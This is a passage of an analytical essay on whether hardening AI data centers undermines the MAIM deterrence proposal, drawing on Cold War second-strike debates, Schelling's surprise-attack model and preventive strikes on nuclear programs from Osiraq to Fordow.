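The comparison correctly shows that a purely defensive structure can be threatening. Neither a missile shield nor a bunker full of computer chips kills anyone, but either could free its owner to do something that a rival had been able to deter. So resilience measures aren't necessarily safe just because most of them can't be used to attack anyone.

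But the two defenses protect against different things. Missile defense would have protected cities from retaliation, so it was most alarming when combined with a plan to strike first. Hardening protects a project from attacks meant to stop it, and the project's owner may never have planned to attack anyone. A company might want to protect a data center simply because it cost billions of dollars.

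The threat of retaliation also protected exposed cities, because an attacker knew that the victim's surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities. An exposed data center has no such protection within the AI competition, because a state with hardly any AI of its own has little to fear from retaliation in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves mention that Russia, with its weak domestic program, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

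Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, because it would make first strikes a permanent part of the relationship instead of ruling them out. He would treat data centers like missile submarines, which become less tempting to attack when they are better protected. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them more like cities, whose protection would embolden their owner. Neither comparison fits exactly, because a data center, unlike a city, may produce the means of dominance.

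Hendrycks and Khoja say critics rely too much on the nuclear parallel, which was meant as a teaching aid. They say MAIM depends on stopping a project early and doesn't require retaliation, or even knowing who was responsible. They prefer to compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. This answers several objections based on nuclear deterrence, but it makes the ABM Treaty a weaker precedent, because the case for limiting missile defense rested on retaliation. A ban on hardening needs its own justification, and the Iranian comparison doesn't provide one, since the state under attack has every reason to bury its facilities deeper.

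MAIM does have one advantage over nuclear deterrence. A threat to disrupt a training run is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war, because the saboteur risks much less by carrying it out. That lower risk also makes sabotage tempting for lesser reasons, such as a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. A data center left open to sabotage for the sake of deterrence is open to sabotage for these reasons too.

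### Backups, spare data centers and who could draw the line

AI developers save copies of a model during training so they can resume after a fault. These copies also help them recover from sabotage, as MIRI points out, so even ordinary backups weaken MAIM a little. But Hendrycks and colleagues propose banning fortified data centers, and a ban on backups would make little sense because developers need them, outsiders could hardly find them all, and a backup doesn't stop a rival from disrupting the same project again.

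Spare data centers, like those in Amazon's availability zones, are a harder case. A reader of Hendrycks's post observed that there were already dozens of major data center campuses, owned by several somewhat independent companies. If developers can move a training run among them, a rival has to disable many sites to stop it. The companies would have made the project more resilient without building bunkers or thinking about foreign sabotage.

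In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM agreed that states could subvert the arrangement by dispersing compute as widely as possible. The commenter suggested that states might agree to centralize their compute even if AI development no longer required it. Companies would then have to give up a safeguard against accidents so that a foreign government could disable them more easily. Their shareholders would be hard to persuade, and the proposal conflicts with Jackson's argument that preparing for accidents gives firms and countries a lasting advantage in AI.

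A rule could allow protection against some attackers but not others. Hendrycks's preference for security against terrorists over security against superpowers is one example, and it could extend to buildings. After the Iranian drone attack on Amazon's data centers, a company might want a roof that stops small drones. If that roof couldn't stop a large missile, a superpower could still intervene. The distinction is less clear for computers, because precautions that keep out skilled criminals also hinder foreign intelligence services.

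The rule could instead forbid specific structures, such as large underground data centers. Governments could write such a rule and probably check much of it by satellite, but the rule would miss dispersal and small hidden sites. Or it could forbid a result, such as a project becoming impossible for rivals to stop within three months. That would cover every kind of resilience. But to apply it, the two sides would have to agree on what each could sabotage, and a government that described its methods would help the other block them. Green and Long found the same problem with clandestine military capabilities.

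A state can also make its project practically unstoppable without changing the buildings, by threatening all-out retaliation against any sabotage. The same defender of MAIM calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. Inspecting data centers would not reveal it. A nuclear power also has some of this protection without announcing anything, at least against large attacks. If deterring sabotage by threat is defection, the strongest nuclear powers start with an advantage that no rule about construction would remove.

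Governments could try to settle these questions by agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja favor talks among several states to clarify the lines over time, backed by inspections. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, doubts that such arms control suits AI. It argues that counting and capping works for weapons but not for a general-purpose technology with countless uses. It also suspects that China, being behind in several important areas, would gain by slowing others down while trying to speed up itself. In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions about AI development, so Washington would have to impose any agreement on them before it could make commitments to Beijing.

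Without an agreement, each rival would decide for itself what counts as a violation. The defender of MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tries to build a large underground data center. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, if communication fails, a state can use an early act of sabotage to signal that the other side has crossed a line. The builder of a spare data center might then learn only after the sabotage that a foreign government considered the project a violation.

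The narrowest workable rule would probably cover only large fortified sites meant for training the most capable models, and leave backups and commercial redundancy alone. But projects could become very hard to stop even if every state obeyed it. The reader who commented on Delaney's review estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could run it at a site small enough to hide.

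## Whether publicized second-strike forces made preemption less tempting

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that protects its AI projects to alarm its rival, while Mazarr expects protection to calm both sides. The Cold War is the longest record for testing this disagreement, because the superpowers spent decades protecting their nuclear weapons from attack and deciding how much to tell each other about those protections.

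### Wohlstetter on building a force that survives

Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a state deters a nuclear attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards, and that keeping enough of them safe would take years of difficult and expensive work. He was disagreeing with many Western writers of the late 1950s, who thought nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible because each superpower could destroy the other.

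One of the people Wohlstetter criticized was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet force of ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber in a very strong shelter would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack. If the Soviet Union fired a thousand missiles at each bomber, and each missile succeeded or failed independently, a missile would need only about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target to produce that result.

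Wohlstetter described six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and surviving an attack was only one of them. The force also had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defenses, and destroy targets that might be sheltered. Polaris, the missile the US Navy was developing for submarines, seemed likely to survive because the submarines would be mobile and hidden. But an enemy could jam communications with them or destroy the command centers, and the small missiles could carry few decoys to help them get past defenses. Minuteman, a land-based missile that the Air Force could disperse and shelter, would have similar trouble with defenses. Wohlstetter expected both missiles to be extremely important, but he warned against believing claims that they would guarantee deterrence.

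He also doubted that dispersal alone would be enough. A squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, but a Soviet missile costing $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about one dollar for every ten the defender lost.

Wohlstetter wanted the United States to "display an actual power to our friends as well as our enemies". He thought its most visible recent response to Soviet rocketry, a plan to base Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, didn't do this. The plan was meant partly to reassure allies. But the missiles would be so close to the Soviet Union that they would get little warning of an attack, and press reports suggested that they would have no bomb-resistant shelters. They could be very useful for launching a surprise attack but probably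 wouldn't survive one. The Soviet Union might therefore conclude that the United States meant to strike first, and Wohlstetter thought this would tend to provoke a war.

### Schelling on the fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling examined how that fear could cause a war that neither side wanted. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) looked for a mathematical model of two rational players trapped by their expectations of each other. The paper, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

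In Schelling's basic model, each side chooses between waiting and attacking. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one side, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −h |
| Attack | h | 0 |

If h is less than 1, both sides do best when both wait. But suppose there is a probability P that the rival will attack anyway, because it is irrational, makes a mistake or has hidden motives. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is the better choice when

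P < 1 − h

A second-strike force makes preemption less tempting by lowering h. If a surprise attack would destroy nearly all the rival's weapons, h might be 0.9, and a government that saw more than a 10 percent chance of being attacked would do better to strike first. If enough weapons would survive to do terrible damage in return, h might be 0.1, and the government could wait unless it thought an attack was more than 90 percent likely.

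Schelling had expected a small fear of attack to grow as each side worried about the other's worries. In this model it doesn't, provided both sides know the probabilities and calculate correctly. If the original risk is enough to make one side attack, the other knows this and attacks too. Otherwise, both wait.

When governments rely on imperfect warning systems, each government's fear of attack can increase its rival's. Such a system may miss real bombers or mistake seagulls for them. A government that becomes more afraid will usually respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may start responding to weaker evidence too. A government confident that its weapons would survive an attack has less need to act on a doubtful warning.

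Schelling therefore thought the United States might benefit if Soviet missile submarines were as hard to find as its own, because the Soviet Union would then have less reason to strike first out of fear. The United States had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found a method first, but perhaps it should also hope that no such method existed. For this to work, the rival has to know that its own force is safe, and Schelling wrote of the force's "manifest invulnerability".

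### Soviet secrecy and the missile gap

The Soviet Union did the opposite of what Schelling recommended by hiding a weak missile force and letting others think it was strong. In August 1957 it announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies knew so little about the missile program that they argued about its size for years. A CIA history (1975) attributes the "missile gap" controversy to this lack of information.

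In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned that the Soviet lead in missiles would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964. An early *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department considered three possible Soviet programs. Under the fastest, Soviet planners could be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American strategic bomber bases. If that had been true, h would have been high for the Soviet Union, and the United States would have had good reason to be nervous.

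*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a September 1961 intelligence estimate that the State Department later published, concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to fire ICBMs at the United States. According to a State Department record from the same month, estimates within the intelligence community had ranged from "a few" to 125. The Soviet Union had apparently decided to build only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

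The CIA history credits spies, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the information gap in late 1961. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site, the evidence included pictures from the new Corona satellites and material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. Air Force intelligence still disagreed, estimating that there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

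Soviet secrecy had therefore succeeded for about four years. It may have discouraged American leaders from risking a confrontation, but it also gave them a reason to build more missiles. They kept building after the truth came out, partly for domestic reasons. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the Air Force had at first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles because it didn't want to fall behind the Navy and its Polaris submarines. He and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended 1,000.

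### The Gilpatric speech of October 1961

In another interview, with the broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric said that he and McNamara had realized by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. McNamara told reporters this informally, which embarrassed the White House. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* observed that counting missiles missed the point, because a country that didn't intend to strike first needed a force that could survive a sneak attack.

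The administration's fullest public statement was the *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, which he gave to the Business Council, a group of executives, in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. In the 1986 interview he said that the administration wanted to use the speech to convince the Soviet Union that it would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade its European allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. President Kennedy read the speech in advance, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made some changes.

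According to excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers able to reach the Soviet Union. He claimed that after a Soviet surprise attack, American forces could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could by striking first. He added that the United States was using "hardening, concealment and mobility" to make its forces even harder to destroy. It was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines, developing a better missile for them and expanding its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

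Green and Long's theory favors disclosures like Gilpatric's. The Soviet Union learned that more submarines were coming, but not where they would patrol, and it couldn't quickly build a countermeasure. If Soviet leaders believed Gilpatric, they had less reason to think a first strike would succeed.

But Gilpatric also made the Soviet force look weak. He spoke of the "hard facts of United States nuclear superiority", and anyone in Moscow who knew the true number of Soviet ICBMs would have realized that the Americans had probably discovered it. A Soviet planner could conclude that attacking the United States would fail, which in Schelling's model makes the Soviet Union more willing to wait. But the same planner could also conclude that the United States might be able to destroy most of the Soviet ICBMs in a first strike, and in the model that gives the Soviet Union more reason to fear waiting.

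### What Moscow concluded

The Soviet Union didn't launch a preemptive attack after the speech, but there is little evidence that it had been about to. The speech may have influenced Soviet leaders' decision to secretly send nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962.

*The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, an internal CIA study from 1964, concluded that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, valued the plan to base missiles in Cuba most for its effect on the balance of power. Forty launchers there would increase the number of Soviet strategic missiles able to hit the United States by more than 60 percent, much sooner than the ICBM program could. In the spring of 1962, American officials kept saying that the balance favored the United States, and the study found that these statements helped confirm Khrushchev's belief that he needed the bases.

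The study doesn't show that Gilpatric's speech caused the decision. Khrushchev also wanted concessions on Berlin, more influence over Cuba and an answer to criticism from China. According to the study, nearly every question about Soviet motives had at least two plausible answers, and it relied on what the CIA knew in 1963, without Khrushchev's private records. Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an excerpt from a former Soviet official's memoir, offers some support from the Soviet side, describing the missiles as a "cheap" nuclear deterrent.

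The same official recalled that Khrushchev lectured his assistants at the end of 1961 about Kennedy's lack of backbone. If the memory is accurate, a speech about American weapons two months earlier had not persuaded Khrushchev that Kennedy would use them. The CIA study likewise suggested that Khrushchev had discounted Kennedy's general warnings because the United States had backed away from using force in Cuba and Laos. This was a problem for deterrence by punishment in particular, because evidence that submarines would survive couldn't prove that a president would order them to fire.

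The speech is therefore mixed evidence. It may have made a Soviet first strike on the United States even less attractive, but it probably also strengthened the Soviet case for a dangerous shortcut by exposing Soviet weakness. A state that publicizes only its own ability to survive an attack may not provoke the same response.

### The danger while a force is still being built

The September 1961 estimate described Soviet ICBMs at unhardened sites, which made them easy to attack. The Americans expected the number of launchers to reach 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and they were right about the growth. According to a later State Department record, an estimated 105 to 120 launchers were operational in October 1963, including about 20 in hardened silos. Destroying the force would have been much easier in 1961 than in 1963.

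The United States didn't attack during those two years. Even a perfect strike on the Soviet ICBMs would have left 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them aimed at Europe, as well as bombers and submarines. U.S. intelligence agencies also thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be, so they might have missed some. The Soviet Union's mixture of forces and the uncertainty about its sites protected it, even though the ICBMs themselves were very exposed.

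In Cuba, the United States acted before the work was finished. According to the CIA study, Khrushchev would probably have preferred to keep the missiles secret until they were all ready, around mid-November 1962, but his government decided it couldn't hide the larger sites from American aircraft. Kennedy publicly warned against offensive weapons in Cuba on 4 September. In the study's assessment, this warning reduced Khrushchev's confidence and made him more eager to delay discovery. After Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and threatened to use whatever force was necessary, Khrushchev agreed within a week to remove the missiles.

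The Soviet missiles in Cuba were close to the enemy and hard to protect, the same faults Wohlstetter had seen in the American Thor and Jupiter missiles. The crisis therefore does not show what happens when a state reveals a well-protected force, but it does support the worry that a rival will act before a new force is ready. Khrushchev's secrecy delayed the American response but also made American leaders angrier, because Soviet officials had assured them that the weapons were defensive.

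### China's tunnels and mobile missiles

China kept its resilience secret for much longer. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and for decades it had only a small missile force and published very little about it. An attacker could not be sure how many missiles there were or whether it had found them all, and that kind of doubt can make an attacker hesitate. Wohlstetter dismissed a different kind of uncertainty when he pointed out that an American planner's ignorance about Soviet missiles wouldn't deter the Soviet Union.

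China later became more willing to show some of its protection. In 2009 its state media described a network of tunnels for the missile force, reportedly about 5,000 kilometers long. China displayed the DF-41, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, in a Beijing parade in 2019, and in September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. The displays were meant for both the Chinese public and foreign governments. Like North Korea's photographs of centrifuges, they showed that the equipment existed but not where it would be in a war.

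In 2011 researchers at Georgetown University suggested that China's tunnels might hold as many as 3,000 warheads, more than ten times the usual estimates. Most specialists thought this was far too high, partly because China hadn't made enough bomb material for that many. The tunnels could lower p in the earlier formula by making an attack less likely to succeed, but they also raised D for at least some observers, who took them as evidence of a much more dangerous arsenal.

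In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images found large fields of unannounced missile silos, about 300 in all, under construction in China's western and northern deserts. Nobody attacked them during construction. By then China already had mobile missiles and submarines, so destroying unfinished silos would not have removed its ability to retaliate. No public record shows that the tunnels or parades prevented a planned attack, so the Chinese case is better evidence about how outsiders interpret a display than about whether it deters them.

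### Counterforce and better sensors

A force can have a reputation for surviving that it no longer deserves. Schelling showed how much this depends on the accuracy of the attacker's missiles. He supposed that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each missile fired at them has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. An attacker would need just over 200 missiles to bring a force of 200 below this level, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. The attacker's task grows faster than the force it is attacking:

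N = M × log₂(M / 100)

Schelling thought that a limit on missiles might be more stable if it allowed both sides more of them. Cheating would also be harder, because a few hidden missiles would make little difference.

Better accuracy weakens this argument. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press put an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo at 9 percent in 1985 and 80 percent in 2017. If Schelling's defender had 400 silos, an attacker would have needed about 5,900 such warheads to leave only 100 intact at the 1985 rate, but only about 375 at the 2017 rate. The silos could therefore have lost most of their value even if they were as strong and as well publicized as before.

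Schelling expected accurate missiles to make concrete shelters inadequate and force states to rely on mobility and concealment. But these can fail too, as they did when the United States secretly learned to track Soviet submarines. For years Soviet leaders may have trusted their submarines more than they should have. This false confidence could have made them calmer in a crisis, but it would have been disastrous if the United States had attacked.

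Advances in AI have revived the worry that an attacker could find and destroy these forces. Software can search satellite, radar and sonar data for launchers or submarines much faster than human analysts can, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a superintelligent AI could help a state defeat nuclear deterrence. But software can't find a launcher that no sensor has observed, and the defender can use decoys or move the launcher before a missile arrives. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and AI raises the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one from 50 to 95 percent. The expected number of survivors falls from 50 to 5, but five launchers might still destroy five of the attacker's cities.

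The attacker would also have to trust a system that it had never used against a rival's whole force. It could test the software on its own submarines or track a few foreign launchers in peacetime, but this wouldn't fully show how the system would perform in a war, and that uncertainty favors waiting. The defender, however, may wrongly believe that its rival has made a breakthrough. It might then prepare to launch its missiles on the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Showing the rival more launchers wouldn't help if the defender itself no longer believed that they could hide.

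### Surviving to retaliate and surviving to continue

Unlike a few surviving centrifuges, a few surviving nuclear weapons can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 units by destroying everything and would lose 40 by carrying out the attack. If it destroys 97 percent of a centrifuge program, it gains 97 units, so the attack is worthwhile. If it destroys 97 of 100 nuclear missiles and each survivor does 50 units of damage in return, it loses 190 units, far more than it gains. A program therefore has to preserve far more of itself than a missile force does, or rebuild very quickly, to have a similar deterrent effect.

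The fear Schelling described also works differently for nuclear and AI programs. His homeowner can save his own life by shooting the burglar before the burglar shoots him. But a state can't protect itself from missiles by bombing the data centers or centrifuge halls of the country that owns them, since the missiles are somewhere else. Attacks on programs are mostly preventive, motivated by fear of what the program will eventually produce. A second-strike force reassures the rival because its owner doesn't have to fire early to avoid losing it, but an indestructible centrifuge hall doesn't reassure the rival, because it can keep making bomb material.

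The parallel is closer if two states are racing to build the same technology and each expects the other to sabotage its work. A state with a fragile program might attack first so that both programs would be delayed. If its program could survive sabotage, it could wait. This is probably the best argument for applying the Cold War lesson to AI, but it assumes that neither state expects whoever finishes first to gain complete control. The superpowers didn't face that problem when they signed the ABM Treaty, because both already had the weapons they feared.

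## Which nuclear programs were attacked and what the attacker knew

Reactors and centrifuges can't retaliate, so attacks on unfinished nuclear programs are a closer test of revealing resilience than the Cold War standoff between missile forces. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The earliest target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany needed for its reactors. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942, bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway.

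The Allies knew where the plant was and that Germany had no other source of heavy water. Later attackers have often known much less about what they would have to destroy.

### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), the first large statistical study of the subject, covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The attacks that states only considered matter because a study of actual attacks alone would leave out any program that deterrence had protected.

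States were more likely to attack when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Attackers would accept substantial consequences if the threat seemed serious enough. The results are evidence against the argument that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks.

Fuhrmann explains that a nuclear program looks especially threatening to another state if the two have a history of violent conflict or if the government running the program is authoritarian. Every state without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, France and India also built or considered building the bomb. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but Israel did not attack its reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a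 major war.

In the journal version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is about 2.8 standard errors above zero, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same result. This confirms the calculation, but not the historical judgments behind the data, such as whether a government seriously considered an attack.

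The findings don't show whether revealing resilience makes an attack less likely. Fuhrmann writes that potential attackers also consider whether a raid could succeed, which depends on their own military strength and on how many facilities they would have to destroy. The number of facilities is a rough measure of dispersal, but it can be very different from the number the attacker knows about. Fuhrmann doesn't list hardening or disclosure among the factors that influence the decision to attack.

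Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. This is compatible with the statistical result on retaliation, which covers many pairs of states. Retaliation may matter a great deal in a few extreme cases even if it makes little difference on average.

### The cases compared

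The table describes each program at the time when another state attacked it or might have done so.

| Program | Open or secret | Concentrated or dispersed | Hardened | Already armed | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Open, with foreign technicians and inspectors | Concentrated | No | No | Yes, by Israel |
| Syria, 2007 | Secret | Concentrated | No | No | Yes, by Israel |
| China, early 1960s | Mostly secret | Several plants | Unclear | No | No, but the US considered it |
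| China, 1969 | Mostly secret | Several plants | Unclear | Yes | No, but the Soviet Union considered it |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Mostly secret, but India knew of the main plant | One main plant, with hidden reserves | Partly | Disputed | No, but India considered it |
| North Korea, 1994 | Partly open to inspectors | Mostly concentrated | No | Probably not | No, but the US considered it |
| North Korea, since 2006 | Partly displayed | At least two enrichment plants in later years | Unclear | Yes | No |
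| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Partly open to inspectors until June 2025 | Dispersed | Yes | No | Yes, by Israel and the US |

Several of these entries are debatable. Iraq opened its reactor to inspectors, but its leaders had hidden their wish for a bomb. The reserve cascades Henderson described made Pakistan's program more dispersed than it looked, and it is hard to say when Pakistan could first have assembled a weapon. Fuhrmann counts North Korea as unarmed in 1994, but inspectors had found irregularities at its plants, so outsiders couldn't be sure how much bomb material it had. Iran could be coded either way because it let inspectors into some plants while it built others in secret.

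Israel bombed both the most open program in the table and the most secret one, so openness doesn't distinguish the programs that were attacked from the rest. Concentration distinguishes them better, since Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site and Israel had to destroy only that site. But North Korea's program was also concentrated in 1994, and nobody bombed it. Iran had the most dispersed and best protected program of any unarmed state in the table, and Israel and the United States attacked it in two successive years.

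### Vulnerable programs that escaped

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. As Fuhrmann recounts, Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would have caused severe blowback. Israel then bombed the reactor on its own. Both governments knew about the exposed building, but they made opposite decisions because Israel felt much more threatened by it.

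The other programs that escaped attack also had protection besides resilience. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key Chinese plants, and even using tactical nuclear weapons against them. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union still seriously considered striking China's facilities during a border crisis in 1969, although China's new weapons gave Moscow another reason to hesitate.

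India considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, in a joint operation with Israel. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi once approved a plan, but the raid never took place, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. Fuhrmann doesn't mention Pakistan's reserve cascades among India's reasons, and they could have influenced the decision only if Indian planners knew about them.

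In 1994 the United States was ready to take much greater risks to stop North Korea's program. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war." North Korea's facilities at Yongbyon were exposed, but its army was within reach of Seoul. The American general Gary Luck predicted that after an Israeli-style raid on Yongbyon, the North Koreans "will be coming south." The crisis ended in an agreement.

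### Whether the 1981 strike slowed Iraq

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in less than two minutes. Supporters of preventive attacks often cite the raid as a success, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the raid caused no substantial delay and may have sped the program up.

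His first reason is that the reactor was bad at making plutonium. Estimates of its possible output ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram a year to Israel's 8, and the Iraqis expected about 2. An advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for its first bomb by the CIA's estimate, and less than eight months by Israel's.

Iraq would also have had to hide the work from visiting inspectors and from French technicians who were always on site. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld.

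After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, about tenfold. It connects the case to the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which a successful military operation makes the attacker less secure in the long run.

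Reiter thinks the best case for the other side is Jeremy Tamsett's argument that the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium and try to enrich uranium, which was harder. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Reiter replies that Iraq hadn't solved other bomb design problems either, so it probably wouldn't have had a weapon by 1991 even if Israel hadn't attacked the reactor.

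Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a conclusion between the two. She found that the attack triggered a new covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. On the first point she goes further than Reiter, who says Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Both agree that the raid strengthened Iraq's commitment. Archives can't settle whether it delayed the first bomb, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with a reactor full of foreign technicians.

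The evidence that Iraq became more resilient is stronger. According to Reiter, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise industrial sites and to hide the heat they gave off. It also taught them to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing, so that they could rebuild quickly. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osiraq was in ruins while the secret program grew elsewhere.

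This resilience partly worked. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities, but some survived because American planners didn't know they existed or where they were. In January 1993, when Iraq was obstructing the inspectors, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant that had survived the war largely intact.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state with only a few facilities may give up because starting again would be too expensive. A state that is partway to producing its own nuclear material may give up or rebuild. A state that has mastered the whole process (her example was Iran) can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its leaders to build the bomb.

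### Fordow becomes public

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant besides the large one at Natanz. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the plant, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). It was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The White House called it "very heavily protected, very heavily disguised" but didn't say exactly where it was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* reports that independent experts searched satellite images and identified possible sites within days.

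Unlike North Korea in 2010, Iran said openly that it wanted the Fordow plant to survive an attack. Its September letter referred to protecting nuclear facilities through "passive defense systems" (IAEA 2009). In a second letter, dated 28 October, Iran said that Natanz was among the sites under threat of attack and that it had therefore decided to set up "contingency centers" (Arms Control Wonk 2009). With Fordow, enrichment would not stop "in the case of any military attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, gave reporters the same explanation.

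These statements come closer to deterrence by denial than anything North Korean officials told Hecker. But Iran made them after years of secret work, and perhaps only because foreign governments were about to expose the plant. Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007, while Iran Watch says work first began between 2002 and 2004 and restarted in 2006.

Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* notes that some official and semi-official Iranian sources suggested that Fordow was meant to deter an attack on Natanz. It calls this doubtful because the planned plant was too small to be of much use on its own for either power reactors or bombs, and concludes that Fordow was probably one of many similar sites. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports that Paul Brannan said the Iranian military had hundreds of tunnel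 facilities in mountains. An attacker that knew about Fordow would therefore have had good reason to suspect other plants, but no easy way to tell which tunnels to bomb.

Fordow's depth gave potential attackers a reason to hold back, because it made a raid less likely to succeed, especially for a country without very large bombs. But it also gave a government that expected to attack eventually a reason to do so sooner, because Iran could move its most sensitive work there and the site might soon be out of reach.

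### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, a large nuclear research and production complex. It dropped the GBU-57, a bomb designed for deeply buried targets, on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). Fordow's depth may have protected it from Israeli bombs during the first nine days of the war, but not from the American ones.

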